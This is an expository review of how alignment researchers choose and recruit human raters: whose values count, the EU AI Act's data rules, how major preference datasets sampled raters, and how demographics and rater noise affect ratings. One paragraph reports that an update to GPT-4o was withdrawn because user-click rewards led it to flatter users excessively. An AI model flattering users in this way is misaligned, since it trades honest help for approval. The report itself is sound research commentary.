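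**Humanity** as a whole is the only human population that includes everyone alive today, and "human values" is the phrase that alignment researchers use most freely. It is also the hardest to study, since no sampling frame covers it. People can also appear to agree more than they do. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles. The review found that they converged on ideas such as fairness, privacy and transparency, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies and other private bodies had written more of them than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

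Choosing among these groups matters less for some products than for others. Nearly everyone affected by a national health service's chatbot lives in the country, so the people affected and the country's residents are nearly the same group. For a general chatbot with users in every country, the two groups differ greatly.

### The term "human values"

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that a developer who aims only for "human values" still chooses whose judgments count, but hides the choice. They borrow "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a term that many groups can rally around because it has no fixed meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, since the phrase doesn't specify whose values or which ones. But to train a model, somebody has to write guidelines, hire raters and collect their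 answers, and these people give the phrase its meaning.

When guidelines define a word like "harmful" in detail, their writers supply most of its meaning, and the raters extend the writers' judgment. The raters supply the meaning themselves if the guidelines leave the word open. *The Empty Signifier Problem* describes a study in which researchers asked raters how far an edit had improved a response "in terms of alignment with human values" without defining the term, so the ratings depended on what those raters took "human values" to mean.

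The phrase does rule some things out, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. Raters from almost any country would reject a reply that helps someone poison a neighbour, and Gabriel finds support for basic human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. The phrase gives the least guidance on questions where raters are most likely to differ, which is also where the choice of panel matters most. Values also change over time, and Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that widespread use of AI may itself alter the values by which people later judge AI. A definition of the target population should therefore include a date as well as a description of the people in it.

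### A vote on who may vote

Even if people vote on who should have a say, somebody must first choose the voters. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and other countries, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers face the same problem if they leave the question to an AI system, because the system's answer would depend on whose views they had set it up to consult.

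Using a fair procedure has the same problem. Großmann agrees that aligning AI with principles from a fair process is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that developers must then decide what counts as fair. Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, concludes that the real power lies in the process for choosing what to align AI with. For example, when a company invites the public to comment on its rules, the company still decides whom to invite and how to use the comments.

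Some starting points are still better than others. An all-male electorate was unjust, but it could vote to extend the vote to women, which is better than having no means of correction. In a single study, the researcher can sensibly stop after naming the target population, giving the reason for choosing it and listing who has been left out. If another defensible population would give the same result, readers can use the study without first settling which population is right.

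### Fixing what the raters are judging

Even well-chosen raters may answer differently depending on whose conduct they think they are judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this on 1,002 American adults recruited through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners, who would all die unless somebody diverted it onto a side rail, where it would kill one other miner. They then answered yes or no to whether diverting the train was morally permissible and whether it should happen.

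Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stood at the switch, and in the second, an advanced robot did. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the fourth, participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
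|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot similarly. When the wording mentioned the programmers, the share who thought the robot should divert the train fell by 10.4 percentage points. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 8 of every 1,000 such experiments (p = 0.008). The gap between the plain robot and the engineers was 13.4 points (p = 0.001).

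The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than a human at the switch is weaker. The engineers scored 7.8 points below the repairman on whether the train should be diverted (p = 0.058) and 8.2 points below him on whether diverting it was permissible (p = 0.050). Chen and Xie say that judgments shifted substantially once human design became visible, but only some of their comparisons clearly support this. They also tested only one dilemma, a highly artificial one, in one country.

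They suggest two explanations. People may be more troubled by programming a robot than by a single desperate decision, because programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. Some participants also objected to letting a machine make the choice at all. An exploratory analysis found no detectable difference in the answers of participants who knew more about AI.

For a developer, "What should the assistant do?" and "What should we train the assistant to do?" may be different questions. A majority favoured diverting the train in all four versions, so recording only the majority verdict would have produced the same label each time. The level of support varied between versions, however, and on a more evenly balanced question the change of wording could reverse the verdict. If raters are to have authority over what a company builds, the question about training seems better, since that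 is what they are deciding.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European Union law gives a partial answer for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services. *Article 10*, quoted here from the European Commission's page as amended in July 2026, requires the data used to train and test these systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the "persons or groups of persons in relation to whom" the developer intends the system to be used.

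For software that sorts job applications, those people are the applicants, so the data should cover applicants like those whose applications it will sort. This doesn't clearly require applicants or the public to judge which applications are good. Recruiters could still supply all the labels.

Other parts of the law are more relevant to the choice of raters. Article 10 requires developers to manage annotation and labelling properly, and to state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that data sets should be sufficiently representative "including the labels". Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create duties by themselves. A regulator might read this one as covering who did the labelling, but the Act doesn't state that explicitly.

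Developers don't have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July delayed them, the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

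### Matters that no panel should settle

Choosing the right population doesn't guarantee that its preferences are a good guide. Gabriel gives three reasons. People sometimes want things that harm them, as in addiction. They sometimes want to harm others, or to control how others live in private. They also adapt their preferences to what they have. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation. Patients who are used to being brushed off might be satisfied with a dismissive reply from the health-service chatbot, in which case even a perfectly representative panel of them would train it to keep giving such replies.

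Giving people more information and time to think would correct some mistakes, but a well-informed person can still be cruel. Gabriel therefore looks for limits that don't depend on counting preferences. Human rights are one candidate, because people with very different beliefs can support them for their own reasons. Another comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably insist that AI be safe, and might require it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

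Neither human rights nor Rawls's imaginary choosers require a panel, but somebody has to interpret both. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but don't settle most questions about how a chatbot should reply. Rights to goods and services would give more guidance, but fewer people accept them. Because Rawls's choosers are imaginary, a philosopher has to work out what they would want. The problem of standing, or whose judgments count, therefore comes up again when somebody decides what no vote may change.

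A short list is still useful, as long as the developer fixes it before collecting ratings. The health service could leave doses to pharmacists, follow the law on when the chatbot may reveal a patient's records, and ask patients about the length and tone of its replies. Some questions would need more than one group's judgment. How strongly the chatbot should urge someone with mild chest pain to call an ambulance depends partly on medical facts and partly on how many false alarms patients would accept to avoid missing a heart attack.

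## Recruiting raters and whom the main datasets reached

After choosing a target population, researchers still have to find members who will do the work. They may hire through a crowdwork platform or a data-labelling vendor, rely on volunteers or a product's users, pay a survey company, or invite people to a public assembly. Each method has its own sampling frame, which limits what the study can claim.

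### Crowdwork platforms

A crowdwork platform is a website where people sign up for short paid tasks. It is a quick and fairly cheap way to reach people who are online, can use the site's language and find the pay worthwhile, but it leaves out nearly everyone else.

Anthropic used two such sites, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, to collect its 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers invited Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one when they were trying to make the model misbehave.

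OpenAI's screening test had favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. Anthropic instead read the conversations of its most prolific workers and kept those who wrote well on varied subjects, guessing that they would also judge replies well. Its researchers and raters agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Anthropic therefore influenced its raters' verdicts less than OpenAI did, but it selected for people who enjoy long, inventive conversations with a chatbot.

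The 2023 audit of feedback research reported that 20 people supplied 80% of Anthropic's data. The original paper gives that figure only for the stage when the researchers were deciding which workers to keep. It separately gives 80% as Mechanical Turk's share of the data. The work remained concentrated after that stage. Anthropic sent its priority tasks to about 30 selected workers, roughly half from each site, and the 15 or so from Mechanical Turk usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons.

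In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) attribute more than 80% of the feedback in Anthropic's dataset to 28 people, all living in the United States and none older than 54. Anthropic's dataset contains 169,352 comparisons, so each of the 28 would have made about 4,800 on average.

The total number of raters is less clear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 115. That may count only those who answered a demographic survey, because Kirk and colleagues list exactly 115 survey respondents, out of 324 raters, for a closely related Anthropic study.

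DeepMind set stricter entry requirements for raters of Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and shows evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) accepted only platform members who lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. For most tasks, they also discarded the work of anyone who passed fewer than 75% of the comprehension checks.

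The Sparrow raters were 54% female and 81% White, and the White share is very close to that in the 2021 census of England and Wales. But all the raters had a degree, whereas only about a third of people aged 16 and over in that census had any higher-education qualification. Only 3% of the raters were 65 or older. The data can therefore support claims about British graduates who do online tasks, but not about the British public.

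Glaese and colleagues don't clearly report how many raters they used for Sparrow. The figure of 533 in Kirk and colleagues' comparison matches the number of well-being surveys the raters completed. Raters filled in a survey after each task that exposed them to harmful language, so one person could have completed several.

PRISM is a more ambitious attempt to draw a varied panel from a single platform. In late 2023 Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid participants for research. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, and most then held about six conversations with chatbots and rated the replies. Kirk and colleagues paid the raters £9 an hour, which came to about £14,850, or less than £2 for each of the 8,011 conversations.

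About two-thirds of Prolific's fluent English speakers lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. To stop residents of these two countries from taking most of the places, the researchers ran 33 recruitment rounds, nearly all limited to one country. The participants were born in 75 countries, but the panel was less global than that sounds. Twenty-three of those countries had one participant each, India had nine and China had four. Nearly half of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East were born in Israel.

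All participants also had to be fluent in English, and about 99% of the text in PRISM is in English. Some had unusual experience with chatbots. Taking part in studies on Prolific was one of the more common answers to a survey question about other uses they had for chatbots.

### Data-labelling vendors

A data-labelling vendor finds, trains and manages raters for its clients. Because professional workforces supply data for the most popular models, vendors may matter more than open crowdwork platforms for the chatbots people use today. A vendor can fill quotas in several countries and recruit specialists, but outsiders rarely learn how it found its workers.

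Meta's Community Alignment dataset is unusually well documented. Zhang and colleagues used a vendor to hire 3,603 people in the United States, India, Brazil, Italy and France. The vendor set pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, or roughly two and a half to eight times PRISM's rate. Raters made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four responses to prompts that they or the researchers supplied.

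The work was much less concentrated than at Anthropic. The median rater made 67 comparisons, close to the average of 65. A few people did far more, and the busiest held 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26.

About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Yet all the raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and raters had to write explanations in English that the vendor's staff used to check their work. In India and Brazil, this requirement excludes most adults. The Hindi comparisons therefore come from Hindi speakers who can also write in English, and who may differ from other Hindi speakers in schooling, income and exposure to foreign media.

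Developers also recruit experts. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of chatbots' medical answers, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer, and a language model then applied those criteria to each response, so a small group of experts could set the standard for a large number of ratings. The ratings can support claims about what those physicians consider a good answer, provided the model applies the criteria correctly, but they give little evidence of what patients want.

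### Volunteers and a product's own users

Volunteers are unpaid, and a popular project can attract thousands of them, but people who volunteer to improve a chatbot tend to have a lot in common. OpenAssistant, an effort to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, had more than 13,500 volunteers who wrote and rated conversations. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) reported in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that 89% of the raters identified as male and that their median age was 26. Ratings from this group can support claims about enthusiasts for open-source AI. The project accepted 35 languages, but Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as predominantly English and Spanish.

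Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also depend on people who choose to take part. By January 2024, about 90,000 visitors had cast its first 240,000 votes. That is fewer than three each on average, so a small group need not have dominated the votes as one did in Anthropic's data. Chiang and colleagues expected most of these visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, and Kirk and colleagues also describe them as a narrow community that asks mainly about coding and other practical tasks. Nobody can check this properly or correct for it without a record of each voter's background. The votes are evidence of which models the site's visitors prefer for the prompts they choose to type.

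A company with a popular chatbot can collect feedback from its own users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but it hears only from those who click. Users may also reward things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users excessively. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' clicks as a reward signal, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

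An organisation that knows who its users are can invite them directly. The health service in the earlier example has a register of patients, which includes people who would never join a crowdwork site. It could write to 5,000 of them at random and offer telephone help to anyone who struggled with the task. If 10% took part, it would have 500 raters, as many as the platform panel had, from a sampling frame that covers nearly all the target population. Non-response would be the main problem, but the health service could use the register to check whether the people who replied were younger or healthier than those who didn't.

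### The six panels compared

In the table, "stated population" means the population that each project's title, abstract or stated aims imply. Several projects qualify this in the main text of their papers.

| Panel | Stated population | Sampling frame | Raters | Concentration of work | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | People in general ("human feedback") | US workers on Mechanical Turk, plus Upwork contractors | Total unclear | 28 people gave over 80% | English |
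| Sparrow, 2022 | People in general ("human judgements") | UK graduates on a crowdwork platform | Not clearly reported | Not reported | English, as a first language |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | People in general ("human preferences") | Anyone who found the project's website | Over 13,500 | Uneven | 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish |
| PRISM, 2024 | People from many countries, and UK and US adults | Prolific members fluent in English | 1,500 | Low: about six conversations each | 99% English |
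| Community Alignment, 2025 | Users of generative AI in five countries | People a vendor could hire who knew some English | 3,603 | Median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | 66% not English |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | People in general ("human preference") | Visitors to the website | About 90,000 | Under three votes each on average | Mostly English |

The two largest panels consist entirely of people who selected themselves, so their size does not make them representative, just as size did not make the *Literary Digest* poll representative. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, a few people did most of the work, so one rater's personal taste could affect thousands of comparisons, and replacing one or two of these raters might noticeably change the dataset.

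### Balanced, matched and representative samples

Researchers often describe a varied panel as "balanced" or "representative". A balanced sample has similar numbers of people from each group, whereas a representative sample resembles the target population, so its groups are usually unequal in size.

Suppose one adult in ten is 75 or older, and a researcher recruits 100 people from that age group and 100 younger adults. If 70% of the younger group and 30% of the older group prefer long answers, 50% of this balanced panel prefer them. The figure for all adults is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%, so the researcher would be wrong to report the 50% as the public's view. The balanced panel is still the better design for comparing the two groups, since a random sample of 200 adults would include only about 20 older people.

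Zhang and colleagues use "balanced" in a different sense. They wanted Community Alignment's raters to match each country's users of generative AI by age, gender, education and ethnicity, and gave the vendor target figures. The vendor could usually invite people in the right proportions, but those who finished the work didn't match the targets. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India the researchers aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the raters were men.

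The researchers ran a second wave of recruitment to reach the groups they had missed. An algorithm then selected 2,215 of the 3,603 raters so that most groups' shares in each country came within five percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity. The shares of people over 55 in France and Italy came within ten points. The researchers call the resulting subsets balanced, but the groups in them are not equal in size. For example, two-thirds of the Indian subset is under 35.

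Selecting raters on three characteristics didn't necessarily help balance a fourth, education. The share of American raters who had completed a post-secondary course or gone on to graduate study was 77.1% in the full panel and 76.5% in the balanced subset. In India it fell further, from 81.7% to 73.8%. Zhang and colleagues still found education the hardest characteristic to balance, and they warn readers not to treat the subsets as fully representative. The selection also left out 39% of the raters.

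Combining the five countries also weights them unequally. India supplies 35% of the raters in the balanced subsets and France 10%, which reflects how recruitment went in each country. Training one model on the combined data therefore gives Indian raters more influence than French ones by default. Researchers can avoid this by analysing each country separately or choosing the weights deliberately.

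PRISM shows that a panel can be skewed even when a platform sells it as representative. Prolific offered samples matched to a simplified census by age, gender and ethnicity, and Kirk and colleagues bought one for the United States and one for the United Kingdom. The service didn't match combinations of these characteristics. If a population were half female and half over 50, with age and sex unrelated, a panel of 50 younger women and 50 older men would match both totals but contain no older women.

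Practical problems made the samples less representative. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to other people before they returned. When a place reserved for one group, such as people over 65, stayed empty too long, Prolific could offer it to a different group. The researchers compared the participants with usable data to the census. The British sample was fairly close, but the American sample had too many White and middle-aged people and too few in a combined category that included Hispanic participants.

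They then tried to select 300 people from each country whose combinations of age, gender and ethnicity matched the census. The census share for Black women aged 18 to 24 came to 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select. This left samples of 230 Americans and 243 Britons. The remaining gaps were about seven percentage points or less, but the American sample was still too White and the British one still had too few people over 65. The researchers note that the smaller samples may also represent the public less well on characteristics the census match ignores, such as income, politics and whatever leads people to join Prolific.

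### Survey companies

Survey companies maintain large panels of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires, and they can often match a sample on more characteristics than a crowdwork site can. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries. YouGov matched each sample to the country's adults by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. These samples support claims about a country's adults much better than the vendor's raters do, although they still include only people who joined a survey panel.

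The survey's cost isn't public, but its design clearly limited the detail it could collect. Each person judged responses to 20 prompts from a set of 60 that the researchers had prepared, such as a request for help with public speaking. They couldn't write their own prompts or continue a conversation. The survey shows how a broad public chooses between a few prepared responses, while the rater dataset shows how a narrower group judges responses to a much wider range of requests. A developer could use the survey to check whether the rater dataset is badly skewed.

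The researchers wrote the survey's responses to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. For these everyday prompts, preferences varied widely within each country but didn't differ significantly between countries on the main values studied. A panel that drew only graduates from each of five countries could therefore miss much of the variety. Countries could differ more on more contentious subjects.

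### Public-input exercises

In a public-input exercise, an organisation invites people to say how an AI system should behave, usually through general rules instead of thousands of ratings. Zhang and colleagues began with one in which about 200 people in each of the five countries rated example responses on the platform Remesh. Participants could also write the responses they would have preferred and vote on other people's. Their answers helped the researchers decide which values to study in the YouGov survey. The researchers say these samples were small and unrepresentative, but the exercise let participants raise concerns that a multiple-choice survey would have missed.

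For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the result. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the comparison and decided against others.

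Public assemblies add group discussion. In a forum that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023, more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material and debated questions about chatbots in small groups. If organisers choose participants well, an assembly can support a claim about what the public would think after hearing the arguments, which may differ from what it thinks now. Kirk and colleagues note that group discussion may produce different results from asking people individually. Assemblies also take hours, so people with caring duties or irregular work are likely to drop out unless organisers pay them and fit around their schedules.

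These exercises come closest to giving raters authority in Coyne's sense, but the companies kept the final say. Anthropic's researchers raised a similar concern in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared preference dataset and give a wider range of people a say in the process. Companies with a financial interest in the result would then no longer choose the panel, though they could still decide whether to train their models on the data.

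## Choosing which characteristics of raters to record

A researcher can match a panel to its target population only on characteristics that somebody has recorded. PRISM matched its American and British samples on age, gender and ethnicity. Matching on these improves the result only if they predict how people judge chatbots. If people disagree mainly because some trust chatbots and others don't, a panel with the right proportion of men can still badly misrepresent the population's judgments.

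### Differences between groups

Several studies have found that demographic groups rate the same text differently. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people whom Prolific matched to the US population on sex, age and race. In one of its four tasks, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how ratings varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant and allowing for some comments being more offensive than others.

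The characteristics worth recording depend on the task. When people rated comments, Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Scores didn't differ detectably by gender or education. In a reading-comprehension task, however, people with a graduate degree did better than those who had stopped at high school.

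DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains many people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations are safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identifies the rules that best describe the majority verdict of each gender, age, education and ethnic group in DICES. Rules found for only one group tended to apply to the conversations on which that group differed from the others, though some were just different ways of reaching the same verdict. The researchers warn against using these differences to predict an individual's judgments.

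*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five replies from a chatbot without safety filters and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender, a subject on which men and women seem especially likely to differ.

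The researchers used a cumulative link mixed model, a regression for ratings that have an order but no fixed distance between points. The step from "agree" to "strongly agree", for example, need not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree". The model estimates how country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity each change a person's odds of giving a higher rating, with the other four held constant. It also adjusts separately for each participant and each context, so that one consistently harsh rater is less likely to be mistaken for a group difference.

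Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did (27.9% in the abstract), and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages are probably differences in odds, not in scores, because this kind of model estimates odds. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men agreed. Similarly, if 50% of liberals found a reply emotionally aware, odds 27% higher would mean that about 56% of conservatives did.

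Ali and colleagues summarise how gender, age, politics and ethnicity affected the five kinds of rating, which makes 20 combinations. Seven showed a statistically significant difference, and the evidence was weakest for the one between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness. The researchers then trained models on different groups' ratings.

Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, although women as a group rated replies more toxic than men did.

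### Group differences that fade on a second look

POPQUORN's regression allowed for differences between comments but not between raters. If one age band happened to include three unusually strict people who gave 150 high ratings between them, the regression would treat those ratings as independent, and the results might show a difference between age groups that was due only to those three people.

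In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the same ratings with an adjustment for each rater. No characteristic then had a clear effect on its own, but the effects of age and gender depended on the text. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women responded differently to comments that named people. The method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so the results don't show that the groups judge alike, but they make the original differences much less certain. The differences that Ali and colleagues found are less open to this objection because their model included the adjustment.

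Some judgments vary little between groups even before any such adjustment. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, collected about 23,000 answers from 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten people judged each of 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is frightened of layoffs should admit it to the team. In dilemmas about empathy, women favoured the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, while American and English raters both favoured it 42% of the time. Leaving aside very small groups, the widest gap on any of the four traits was six percentage points, between people aged 18 to 34 and people aged 45 to 54.

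However, these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences can cancel out. If women chose the empathetic action more often than men in family disputes but less often at work, their overall rates could match. The stable averages are good evidence that no group is much more empathetic overall, but weak evidence that the groups agree about any particular dilemma.

### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

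A real difference between groups can be nearly useless for predicting what one person will think. Suppose 54% of women and 44% of men find a joke offensive, and the population is half women. Overall, 49% find it offensive, so the best guess for a person of unknown sex is "not offensive", which would be right 51% of the time. Guessing "offensive" for women and "not offensive" for men would be right 55% of the time.

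Sex explains only about 1% of the variation in these answers. Two people of the same sex agree about 50.5% of the time, compared with 49.5% for a man and a woman. Yet a majority vote would label the joke offensive in a large panel of women but not in a large panel of men.

A person's answer depends on what people in general think of the joke, how the person's group differs from that, and everything else about the person. In this example, the last of these is by far the largest part. When a researcher averages the answers of many people in each group, their personal differences largely cancel out and the difference between the groups becomes visible.

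Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found much the same pattern in real ratings. They calculated how much of the variation between people's ratings of the same text each demographic characteristic could explain. No single characteristic explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN, or 6.2% in D3CODE, which has raters from different parts of the world. Pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time overall, and agreement differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

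The researchers also asked language models to predict ratings with and without the raters' demographic details. With the details, the models' accuracy on individual ratings stayed at about 59%, but their average squared error in predicting a group's overall judgment fell by 11–13%.

In a stricter test, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) trained a language model on five datasets, including parts of POPQUORN and DICES, to predict how individuals would rate a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number. On new texts rated by raters from the training data, the demographic details improved predictions somewhat and the identification number improved them much more. For raters who were not in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference.

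Most of the apparent benefit for raters in the training data came from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data. If the panel had only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identified her, and the model could learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. This is a reason for caution about *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), which reports that combinations of characteristics help substantially where single ones don't. Such a gain is evidence about groups only if it also appears for raters the model wasn't trained on.

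Age and sex predict individuals' preferences poorly, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to guess what a particular user prefers. It matters less for recruiting a panel, where the aim is to get the average right. If 70% of the panel judging the joke were men, 47% of the panel would find it offensive, compared with 49% of the population. The error is small because sex makes only a modest difference here. It would be larger if the panel were more unbalanced or the characteristic made a bigger difference to people's judgments.

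### Attitudes, values and experience

Researchers have therefore looked for characteristics that divide people more sharply. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that people's moral values and their past rating behaviour predict safety ratings better than demographics do. It adds that this information is expensive to collect and that demographics can still be a useful substitute.

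Raters' experience may matter too. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The strongest predictors of a high score were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores. The regression, as described, adjusted for differences between prompts but not between raters, so a few unusual people could have produced some of these effects. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) found that people's empathy and demographic background correlated with which replies to dilemmas they preferred. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) considers what people reveal about their jobs, hobbies and relationships.

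Attitudes can predict ratings well because they are close to the judgment itself. A person who thinks hate speech is a serious problem will probably label more comments as hate speech. This link doesn't explain much, but a researcher could still use it to correct for a panel with too many such people. To do that, the researcher has to know how common the attitude is in the target population, which a census usually won't show.

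Broad questions about values can also put people with opposite preferences in the same category. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some participants wanted facts from expert sources, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted the chatbot to state unpopular truths. A variable called "values truthfulness" would not distinguish between these groups.

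Written answers are also hard to turn into variables. Two people who independently coded a sample of these answers reached moderate agreement (kappa = 0.49). A concrete question would be easier to analyse, such as "If most experts agree but many people don't, should the chatbot present both views?"

### Telling disagreement from noise

Raters' characteristics cannot explain ratings that the same raters would not repeat. In 1964 the public opinion researcher Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

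Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM. One participant scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form from whatever strikes them at the time. For example, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at both 87 and 54, and it could have seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The classification depends on the researchers' reading of each case, and they picked only inconsistent ratings, so 25 out of 44 isn't an estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

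Their best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result comes from the *PluriHarms* data and uses a different measure. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's scores. They counted people with a ratio above the median as highly inconsistent, so the filter removed about half the panel.

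Raters can look inconsistent on this measure without contradicting themselves. A rater who objects to a prompt about selling drugs but accepts one about avoiding an overdose will look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week, while a rater who condemns every prompt about drugs will look consistent. Some of the people removed may have had no real opinion, but others may have drawn finer distinctions.

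The filter also changed the balance of opinion, because the more consistent half gave harm scores that were on average 13 points higher than the other half's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent half would raise the panel's average by about 6.5 points, and any prompt scoring just below 50 could change from harmless to harmful.

The 18.6% figure is somewhat unclear because the researchers don't report the total number of prompts behind it. In simulations with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent ones changed it for 11. If the percentage combines both counts, there were about 150 prompts, and removing the less consistent raters changed the verdict for about 11% of them.

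Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They take this to mean that researchers can't screen out unreliable people in advance. It also means that filtering out inconsistent raters could shift a panel's average opinion while leaving its mix of ages, sexes and political views roughly the same, so a researcher who checked only the demographics would miss the change.

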